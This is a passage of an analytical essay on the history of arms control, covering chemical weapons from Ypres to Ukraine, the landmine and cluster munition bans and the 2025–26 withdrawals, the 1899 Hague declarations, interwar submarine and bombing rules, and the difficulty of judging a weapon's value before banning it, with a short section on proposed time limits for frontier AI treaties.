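Armies had already used poison gas, landmines and cluster munitions on a large scale when most states renounced them. Governments therefore knew more about what they were giving up than they had with blinding lasers, and officers could name uses for all three. The bans suggest that states will sometimes give up a useful weapon. But several governments have used gas despite the bans on it, and five European states left the treaty banning landmines between December 2025 and February 2026.

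### Gas in the First World War

The 1899 Hague declaration against gas covered only projectiles. The first attempts to use gas in the First World War achieved nothing. Scharre and Lamberth recount that French troops threw tear gas grenades in the open in August 1914, and the gas quickly dispersed. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops without effect. In January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas liquefied in the cold. Germany kept trying because the war had reached a stalemate and it feared that France would field a working gas first.

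On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the Allied trenches. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and many others fled, leaving a gap in the line. The Germans failed to exploit it, partly because their infantry hesitated to walk into the cloud. Germany claimed the attack was legal because the gas had not come from projectiles. Britain used the same method at Loos that September, and some of the gas blew back over its own lines.

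Both sides then developed better masks and more toxic chemicals, and switched to firing gas from artillery. By the end of the war they had used 21 toxic agents and 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's total deaths. That is more than 700 shells for each death. Gas injured around a million more people and forced whole armies to fight in masks, but it did not break the stalemate.

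### The Geneva Protocol and the unused stocks

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them. Many parties declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so for them the protocol was in effect a no-first-use pledge. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

During the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, for example against captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no protection. American planners considered it for the invasion of Japan. These powers never used gas against each other on the battlefield, apart from a few incidents in Poland that may have been accidents or breaches of orders. Japan did use gas against China,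 which had none. Italy had done the same in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

### Why the main powers held back

Fear of retaliation explains well why gas was used against China and Ethiopia, since neither could retaliate with gas. Sometimes that fear was mistaken. Only Germany had nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, but one of the chemists in charge of them reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too.

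But retaliation was just as certain on the Western Front in 1917, and both sides used gas there constantly. The threat of retaliation can stop a government from using gas first, but once both sides are using it, neither gains by stopping alone. Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, but their early restraint collapsed in 1940.

The poor performance of gas against protected troops helps explain the difference between the two wars. In 1915 nobody knew how little gas would achieve. By 1939 soldiers had masks, and commanders remembered that gas had not won the last war. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military staff to work out whether using gas would benefit Britain, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They answered that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate against British civilians. Either reason alone might not have been enough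 to rule out gas, because a weapon that achieves little is still worth using if the enemy cannot respond.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that gas still had some value because it forces enemy troops to wear masks. But if both armies have gas, both must fight in masks and neither gains an advantage. Gas therefore gave the main powers little advantage over each other, though it gave a one-sided advantage against an enemy without gas or good masks.

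The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered a different explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared British and German restraint in gas, submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and found that each service's beliefs about how to fight predicted its conduct better than the balance of forces or the law did. The Royal Air Force was built around long-range bombing and wanted to bomb. The German army was organized for rapid advances, and gas would have contaminated the ground its own men and horses had to cross, so few of its officers pressed for its use.

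Legro's account fits the contrast between gas and bombing, while fear of retaliation does not. But it conflicts with the military-value claim less than it seems to, because that claim rests on each state's own judgment of a weapon, and Legro explains where that judgment came from. The difference between the two explanations matters mainly when habit leads officers to underrate a weapon that would have helped them.

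In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither fear nor uselessness explains why governments singled out gas, since flamethrowers and high explosives also kill horribly. He traced the stigma to the 1899 declaration, which marked gas as a weapon that "civilized" states did not use. Because of the stigma, commanders needed political permission to use gas, and armies put less effort into preparing for it. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first, although it had not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

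Churchill's minute and the Holocaust both count against a strong version of this argument. The Nazi government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers, so it did not keep gas off the battlefield out of revulsion. Price's account better explains why using gas required a decision by heads of government, when generals could order a bombardment with ordinary shells on their own authority.

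### Iraq's use of gas against Iran

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Geneva Protocol long before they went to war in 1980. Iraq began using mustard gas in 1983 and the nerve agent tabun in 1984, and UN investigators soon confirmed that gas had been used. Iran attacked with massed infantry who had too few gas masks, and it had little ability to retaliate with gas. The evidence that Iran used chemical weapons is much weaker than the evidence against Iraq, though Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used them extensively. In 1988 nerve agents helped Iraq retake the Faw peninsula, and Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the Iraqi town of Halabja. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it.

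In 1991 Iraq did not use gas against the American-led coalition it was fighting, although it still had large stocks. Iraq had the same leader as in 1988, much the same army and the same treaty obligations, so a change in military culture or moral feeling is an unlikely explanation. But coalition troops, unlike Iraq's earlier enemies, had protective suits, and Washington had threatened severe retaliation. Coalition air attacks may also have made gas harder to deliver, but the comparison still favors retaliation and protection over culture and morality as explanations.

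### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It extended an earlier ban on using chemical weapons to a ban on possessing them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its main terms. Members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy those they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction, makes routine inspections and investigates alleged use. It can also inspect a member's site at another member's request. Chemical companies, whose plants the inspectors would visit, helped work out the rules.

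The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside it. Members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks by 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons, nerve agent rockets, in Kentucky in July 2023.

Giving up chemical weapons was a greater sacrifice than ending the American biological program. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs had defended chemical weapons more firmly than biological ones, and Nixon had kept the chemical weapons. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States and Russia later gave up the means to retaliate. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States would not use gas even in response to a gas attack.

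By then, the great powers had accurate conventional weapons and nuclear arsenals, and their old chemical stocks were expensive to guard. Iraq had also shown that smaller states could make gas and benefit from it. Strong states could therefore expect to gain from a world without gas, as they could from one without biological weapons. The stigma presumably made the choice easier, since no government wanted to publicly defend keeping gas.

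The timing also helped, because officers had less reason to insist on keeping gas when they did not expect a major war. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the following decade.

### Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It handed over about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals but went on using chlorine, a common industrial chemical that members may own but may not use as a weapon. OPCW members later suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization.

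In the latest official finding on Syria, issued on January 21, 2026, investigators for the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016. The cylinder hit a cave system about 300 meters from a hospital, injuring 35 identified people and affecting dozens more. The helicopter was part of an offensive to stop opposition forces from advancing on Hama. This suggests that the attack had a military purpose as well as that of terrorizing people who could not retaliate with chemical weapons.

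The new Syrian government, which replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024, gave those investigators full access to the country for the first time and has revealed weapons that Assad had hidden. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, but Syria disclosed these bombs only after its government changed.

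In Ukraine, Russian forces have used gas mainly to drive soldiers out of cover. The convention allows police to use tear gas but prohibits it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) reported in February that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades collected from Ukrainian dugouts and in the soil where they had landed. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Dutch and German intelligence confirmed Russian use of chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces. The agencies called the use of both chemicals standard practice among Russian troops and said Russia's military leaders supported it.

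By November 2026 Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022. Of these, 3,000 required medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Ukraine's investigation, carried out with the OPCW's help, linked a grenade dropped in September 2024 to the Russian military. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that on November 25 officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

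Few soldiers have died from the gas itself. By mid-2025, Ukraine had counted over 9,000 gas attacks and attributed at least three deaths directly to chemical exposure. The Dutch ministry says far more soldiers were killed by conventional weapons after the gas forced them into the open. This supports Scharre and Lamberth's view that gas can be valuable without killing anyone. Small drones have probably made it more valuable, because a pilot can drop a gas grenade into a particular trench without waiting for the wind. Russia also has little reason to fear that Ukraine will respond with gas, because Ukraine belongs to the convention and depends on Western governments that support the ban.

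Even so, Russia has mostly used tear gas rather than nerve agents, which would kill far more people, and it denies doing so. The norm against chemical weapons may explain both the choice of tear gas and the denials, although Russia could also fear that a nerve agent attack would lead the West to give Ukraine much more help.

### The bans on mines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. It can delay attackers or guard a position with few soldiers, but it may also maim a farmer decades after the war. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a review of 26 conflicts by a former British army engineer, who found that such mines rarely had much effect on the outcome. The Red Cross was campaigning for a ban at the time, but dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the conclusion.

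According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed a ban on antipersonnel mines in Ottawa on December 3 and 4, 1997. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer them. The United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea and did not sign when the other negotiators refused. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members and 31 states outside the treaty at the end of 2025.

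Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. They are effective against spread-out troops and vehicles, but many bomblets fail to explode and act like mines. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of states bypassed the consensus rule that had blocked action in UN talks. These states committed to a ban before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. More than 100 states have joined the resulting 2008 convention, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

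Allowing votes produced a stronger text but removed the need to satisfy the states with the most to lose. Both treaties fit the military-value claim fairly well, since states that relied on the weapons mostly stayed out and those that joined kept close substitutes. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the bans look simple but their definitions contain complicated exceptions. The mine treaty does not cover mines designed for vehicles or charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. The cluster treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each is fairly heavy, seeks out a single target and can disarm itself.

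Neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty has a standing inspection system. Members report on the destruction of their own stocks. A state could hide some mines, but they would give it little advantage over its neighbors, who could therefore tolerate the risk.

The war in Ukraine has tested the two bans. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster shells, partly because ordinary ones were running short. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports new use of anti-personnel mines by both countries and by Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians.

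### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention first, giving notice in September 2024 and formally exiting on March 6, 2025. Its defense minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it will refuse to use. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that treaty.

All five then left the mine ban. The notice dates below come from Human Rights Watch (2025), and the exit dates come from MAG, a mine clearance charity.

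| Country | Joined the mine ban | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the withdrawals from that treaty as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Amnesty International (2025) said Finland's withdrawal, soon after Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban, went against decades of progress. Lebanon has since joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which now has 162 member states.

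The five governments gave military reasons. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) cites "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" and says withdrawal will let Finland bring the mines back. The defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had recommended withdrawal in March 2025 so that their forces could choose any weapons that might help defend NATO's eastern border. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Finland and Lithuania planned to start making mines in 2026, so the withdrawals were probably more than a signal to Moscow.

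The threat had changed between 1997 and 2025, while the cruelty of mines and the treaty's text had not. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2023 its dense minefields helped stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Before any of the withdrawals, there was new evidence of how mines could help a defender. It does not show how much anti-personnel mines contributed, because Russia mixed them with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty never banned. But anti-personnel mines make it much harder for soldiers to clear the anti-vehicle mines by hand.

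Finland's record also suggests that it judged the value of mines by the threat from Russia. It stayed out of the treaty for the treaty's first 15 years because it wanted mines for its long eastern border, then joined when the danger seemed low and destroyed about a million mines. Norway also borders Russia and has remained a member. Its border with Russia is under 200 kilometers long, while Finland's is more than 1,300, so mines may be worth less to Norway.

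Reciprocity had restrained the use of gas, but it could not keep these states in the treaty. A minefield helps a defender whether or not the attacker has mines, so rival stocks do not offset each other. Russia had also never joined the ban, so its neighbors had accepted a limit that did not bind their most likely enemy. They could safely do so only while an attack seemed unlikely.

The exit rules gave governments that expected to need mines a reason to leave the treaty while they were still at peace. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, a member, therefore cannot leave while it is fighting. It has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty, but the treaty does not allow suspension.

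## Judging a weapon's value before it matures

The five states that left the mine ban knew what they had given up, because armies had laid mines for generations. Governments have sometimes had to decide whether to restrict a weapon that barely existed. At The Hague in 1899, delegates from 26 countries restricted explosives dropped from balloons, shells that spread gas, and bullets that expand in the body. A major war tested all three restrictions within twenty years.

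### What the delegates accepted and refused

Russia called the Hague Peace Conference to slow the arms race, and its delegates proposed freezing much of the technology of war. According to *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an American delegate's account from 1900, the other delegates accepted little of this. They rejected limits on gunpowder, high explosives and field guns. No army had yet adopted automatic rifles. Nine states voted to ban them, six voted against and six abstained, and Russia was the only great power in favor. A ban on building warships with rams failed because a few governments objected, and a proposal to outlaw submarines in battle also failed.

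A subcommittee first voted to permanently ban dropping explosives from balloons or similar new machines. Captain William Crozier, an American weapons expert, then persuaded the full committee to limit the ban to five years. He argued that nobody could drop bombs accurately from the balloons of the day, so the bombs might hit people uninvolved in the war and give the attacker no advantage. He added that inventors might change that, and he wanted governments to be free to reconsider the ban.

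Historians have disagreed about Crozier's role. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* quotes one historian who wrote that Crozier fought to make the ban permanent, and another who counted the Americans among the most active opponents of a permanent ban. The delegate's account supports the view that Crozier opposed a permanent ban, because it credits him with the motion for a five-year one.

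The United States cast the only vote against banning gas shells. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, gave three reasons:

- No such shell was in practical use and nobody had tested one properly, so delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or would injure people more than necessary.
- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and armed forces now used both without scruple.
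- It was illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when a navy could lawfully torpedo a ship at midnight and drown four or five hundred.

An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1927) quotes Secretary of State John Hay's instructions to Mahan and his colleagues. Hay saw no clear benefit in restraining American inventors and doubted that an agreement would survive the temptations of war.

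Crozier supported a short ban because little was yet known about the weapon's value, while Mahan opposed any ban for the same reason.

Delegates knew much more about expanding bullets, because Britain already made one at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, said that ordinary full-metal-jacket bullets did not reliably stop a charge. One man in India had walked to a British hospital after five of them went through him. The committee voted 20 to 2 to ban expanding bullets, with Britain and the United States against. A Dutch delegate reminded the British that the ban would not apply to their colonial wars, but they still refused to sign.

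### How the judgments fared by 1918

According to *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, states agreed to the balloon ban partly because aviation was undeveloped. The ban expired in 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. When Belgium proposed renewing it in 1907, thirty states were in favor, although Germany made its support conditional on unanimity. Papers Past's *The Peace Convention* reports that five states, including France and Russia, voted against and nine abstained.

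The renewed ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Neither Italy nor the Ottoman Empire had ratified it when Italian airmen dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. In the First World War, German airships and airplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

Crozier was right about the balloons of 1899 and that inventors would improve on them. But the ban expired just as it might have begun to restrain anyone. Bombing was still inaccurate in 1918, and aircraft were more useful for finding artillery targets. The governments that refused to renew the ban in 1907 were therefore protecting the potential military value of aircraft.

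Germany's use of gas from 1915 proved Hay right about temptation. Mahan's doubts about the cruelty of gas also have some support. The U.S. Naval Institute article attributes about 30 percent of American casualties to gas and reports that 2 percent of those men died, compared with 24 percent of the other casualties. These figures make gas look milder than it was, since Americans reached the front after armies had developed good masks. They also leave out how much the survivors suffered.

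Mahan had warned that nobody could prove gas would not be decisive. Gas did not decide the First World War, but the same article argues that Germany twice wasted a chance to win it, by trying out chlorine in 1915 and mustard gas in 1917 on small sectors instead of saving them for a general offensive. The article was urging the US Navy to prepare for chemical warfare, so it may overstate the value of gas. If it is right, though, that value depended on how an army first used gas, which no test of a shell in 1899 could have revealed.

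Of the three bans, the bullet ban lasted best. The delegates understood the weapon's effects, and few of them wanted it. Germany and the United States had told the conference that they were satisfied with ordinary bullets. Only Britain had claimed to need anything more, and mainly for wars that the ban did not cover. Britain joined the ban in 1907, and the European armies mostly kept to jacketed bullets in the First World War, although each side accused the other of breaking the ban.

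### Submarines and bombers between the wars

Germany had no submarines until 1906. In April 1917, two months after it told its crews to sink merchant ships without warning, German submarines and mines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and British leaders feared losing the war.

Britain failed to get submarines abolished at Washington in 1922, so governments tried to regulate their use. A treaty signed there never took effect because France did not ratify it. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol set out similar rules, and Germany accepted the protocol. A submarine could attack warships freely, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to put the passengers and crew in a safe place, and lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as one. The only exceptions were for ships that refused to stop or resisted a search.

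A submarine had no room for another ship's crew. On the surface, a single gun could sink it, and its target could radio for warships. Obeying the rules therefore meant giving up the concealment that made submarines useful. The rules were also based on the assumption that merchant ships would stay out of the fighting, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio.

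On September 3, 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* and killed more than 100 people. Its captain had orders to follow the rules and apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany then removed the restrictions step by step, and by August 1940 its submarines could sink almost any ship around Britain without warning. The United States, which had championed the rules in 1922, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

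Efforts to limit bombing did not get as far. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules that would have allowed airmen to bomb only military targets, but governments never adopted them. At a disarmament conference in Geneva in 1933, Britain proposed abolishing bombing except for "police purposes" in remote regions, meaning those in its empire. Delegates also struggled with the fact that a country could turn airliners into bombers. When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany had only promised, in reply to an appeal from President Roosevelt, not to bomb civilians.

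Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre trace the collapse of this restraint to August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler began the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rule is hard to keep if a military can break it by accident.

The accident mattered, but restraint was already weak. German aircraft had devastated Warsaw and Rotterdam, and Britain had been attacking industrial targets in Germany at night since May 1940. A British study in 1941 found that only one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Daylight raids were more accurate, but Britain lost too many aircraft in them. Britain could either stop bombing Germany or bomb whole cities, and in February 1942 the government secretly ordered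 its bomber force to attack cities.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states showed restraint at first and abandoned it once war revealed the practical difficulties. War showed how much submarines and bombers could destroy, but also that they could not do what the rules required. Negotiators had written rules for a submarine that could behave like a small cruiser and a bomber that could hit a factory. Complete bans would have avoided this problem, but navies wanted submarines to attack warships and armies wanted bombers to attack enemy armies.

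### Experts' mistakes in both directions

In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Harry Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. That December Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that nobody knew how to build an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles, and that Americans could leave such a rocket out of their thinking. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Bush knew weapons well, and his estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was about right.

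Experts have overrated weapons too. In 1937 British planners expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in 60 days, but German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in all of the Second World War. The rams that several governments refused to give up in 1899 soon became almost useless, because guns and torpedoes kept warships too far apart to ram each other.

Underrating a weapon makes banning it seem like a small sacrifice. If anyone had proposed a ban on intercontinental missiles in 1945, a government that shared Vannevar Bush's doubts about them could have signed it readily, and would have regretted it when the missiles became possible. Overrating a weapon can lead a government to keep a weapon of little use, as with the ram, but it can also push governments to negotiate. Fear of the bomber was one reason they spent so long discussing it at Geneva.

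### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Famous mistakes like these cannot show how often experts are wrong, because people tend to forget the forecasts that came true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, sought more systematic evidence by searching for works from the 1990s that predicted what weapons would exist by about 2020. They settled on five: a magazine article, a think tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 predictions from these works, such as that an unmanned ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

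Ten senior Army scientists then scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with between four and ten of them assessing each prediction. A prediction counted as entirely true if any advanced country had a tested system, sold one, or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, but it varied a good deal by type of technology.

| Type of technology | Average score |
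|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 predictions about information technology averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technology averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that found a similar gap in predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50 percent in other fields. The reasons are unclear, but computing power was already improving steadily in 1967, which may have made its future easier to predict.

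A study that Kott and Perconti cite is less encouraging. It found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful. That study counted a forecast as successful only if its date was roughly right, whereas Kott and Perconti's own study counted any forecast that had come true by the deadline.

The score of 0.76 probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to assess, and did not count new technologies that nobody in the sample had predicted. They call that second omission perhaps the most serious limit of the study, since an unforeseen weapon can be a catastrophic surprise. They also removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the scoring harsher. The study excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and purely naval and air technologies, so it leaves out most of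 the weapons that governments have tried to ban.

A more basic problem for arms control is that the scientists judged only whether a technology would exist, and deliberately left aside how much difference it would make in war. A forecaster in 1899 could have correctly predicted gas shells, submarines and bombers by 1918 without knowing that submarines would nearly starve Britain. A government deciding whether to renounce a weapon needs to know how useful the weapon will be in war, and the study offers no evidence that anyone can predict that.

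### Deciding early or late

A ban is politically easy to accept while a weapon is still an idea, because no regiment has trained with it, no factory depends on it and no general has built a war plan around it. But governments do not yet know what they are giving up, and once they do, the weapon has defenders. David Collingridge described the same dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People cannot foresee the need to change a technology while change is still easy, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

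Ignorance of a weapon's value can make a ban harder, because a government that cannot rule out a decisive weapon may refuse to give it up. Mahan refused for this reason, and the great powers would not renounce the automatic rifle before any of them had one. An early ban is most likely when governments can already see that the weapon will not be worth much. That was roughly the case with blinding lasers in 1995, when armies had prototypes and knew that guns could do the same job.

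Waiting has another drawback when rivals develop a weapon at different speeds, because each then wants a ban that suits its own position. This happened with MIRVs. Had the superpowers negotiated before either tested them, the two would have been equal, but they would also have known less about why MIRVs were dangerous. In 1899, Russia's delegate made a similar argument about rifles, saying it was a good time to stop introducing new types because all armies had much the same rifle. The proposal allowed improvements to existing types, but the delegates could not agree on what counted as a new one.

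### Time limits and ways out

Crozier's time limit makes a ban easier to accept when a weapon's future value is unknown, because a government gives up less by signing. Suppose a government thinks a new weapon has a one in five chance of eventually being worth 100 to it, and will otherwise be worth nothing. A permanent ban would bring a benefit of 10 by avoiding an arms race, but an expected loss of 20 from giving up the weapon, so the government refuses. A five-year ban brings a benefit of only 2, but if the weapon cannot be ready within five years, the government gives up nothing, so it signs.

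The problem with a time limit is that the government will renew the ban if the weapon has turned out to be useless, but not if it is worth 100. Time limits therefore tend to preserve bans on useless weapons and end the others, which is roughly what happened to the balloon ban. A weapon whose advantages cancel out when both sides have it could be an exception, provided that each side could catch the other cheating.

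Some time limits have worked better. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By then everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do. But the treaty had let five powers keep theirs, and most other members had none and did not want their neighbors to get them.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to end or loosen an agreement on a technology whose risks and benefits are both uncertain. A fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it expires whether or not the danger has passed. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last years preparing for it.

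Most arms treaties handle surprises by letting a member leave. Finke surveyed eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for members leaving early, often after "extraordinary events" that threaten a member's supreme interests. Such a clause makes it safer to sign before the weapon's value is known. It also lets a member leave when that value rises, as the United States did over missile defense.

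Finke suggests a four-month notice period for a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI, because the fastest construction of a large data center so far took about that long. With a longer period, an outsider might catch up before members could respond. Coe and Vaynman's model also makes a deal depend on how fast a rival can arm. Battleships took years to build, so a treaty on them could safely have required years of notice.

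A more ambitious remedy is to postpone the hard decision. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its members to research before they agreed on binding cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Finke thinks AI is advancing too fast to do the research first, and proposes imposing limits immediately and giving a new organization five years to work out when it would be safe to relax them. If members could not agree on the organization's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that AI would still advance under a cap on computing power, because better training data and algorithms would improve it. Governments would also have to accept the limits before they knew what they were giving up, which Mahan refused to do.

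### Wording that inventors cannot get around

A ban on a young technology also has to cover versions that nobody has yet invented. The bullet declaration defined the banned bullets by their construction, which Crozier thought was a mistake. He proposed to forbid any bullet that inflicted "wounds of useless cruelty", meaning more injury than was needed to put a soldier out of action. He argued that a competent designer could evade the committee's wording by making a bullet that turned end over end inside the body. Such a bullet might be worse than the one the committee wanted to ban.

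In 1910 Britain adopted a fully jacketed rifle bullet with a light filling in its tip, which made it heavier at the back and liable to tumble when it hit someone. Whether or not it was designed to do this, British soldiers fired it throughout the First World War without breaking the 1899 Hague declaration against expanding bullets. The gas declaration had a similar weakness. It covered only shells whose sole purpose was to spread gas, which left out gas released from cylinders and shells that also scattered metal balls.

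The committee's objection that Crozier's wording was too vague was also fair. Britain supported language about useless cruelty because it maintained that the Dum Dum bullet was not needlessly cruel. Crozier replied that his text would forbid the bullet if someone proved the case against it, but no court existed to hear the case. The delegates never voted on his amendment.

Later negotiators have defined banned weapons by their purpose so that a ban also covers new technology. Because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids agents held for hostile purposes, its members could confirm at their review conferences that it covers genetic engineering, without amending the text. But a ban on purposes is hard to verify, as the Soviet program showed, and governments accept that only if a weapon has little military value. For weapons they value highly, they have preferred to limit things they can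 count, which leaves designers free to improve whatever is not limited.

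## Whether the pattern is a law or an effect of which cases are counted

Most of the cases so far fit the military-value claim, at least roughly. But these cases are famous in the history of arms control because governments argued about the weapons involved. If those weapons differ from the rest, the fit could come from selection bias, a false pattern produced by unrepresentative cases. Researchers have compiled much longer lists of agreements that could be used to check this, but none of the researchers set out to measure what a weapon was worth to governments before its fate was known.

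### Three lists of agreements

Vaynman has catalogued about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes arms control slightly more common than war between states. She counts any written agreement in which actual or potential enemies restrain their armed forces, so the list includes demilitarized zones and the Treaty of Versailles, whose terms the victors imposed on Germany in 1919, as well as treaties on particular weapons. For each agreement she records how the parties check on each other, from self-reporting to inspections. Her dataset also covers pairs of rivals that signed no agreement, and events such as elections and riots that might have changed a rival's policy. A researcher can use it to compare rivals with and without agreements, but not to compare restrained weapons with unrestrained ones.

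*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a database of arms agreements since 1817, first released in June 2024. The centre also records the weapons and facilities that agreements cover and the means of verifying them. Wan and colleagues analyzed 128 of these agreements, dated from 1817 to 2021, and found that nearly 40 percent have no provision for oversight. States may accept such agreements because the weapons matter little to them or because they expect to notice any breach, and the figure does not show which.

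Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. For each attempt, their table gives the kind of restriction, whether it was legally binding, what motivated it and whether it succeeded. The table has no column for military value, even though they give it a lot of weight.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rating the weapons. It divides 31 of the centre's agreements into high and low risk, but this is a judgment about danger, made long after states had signed.

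### What the lists leave out

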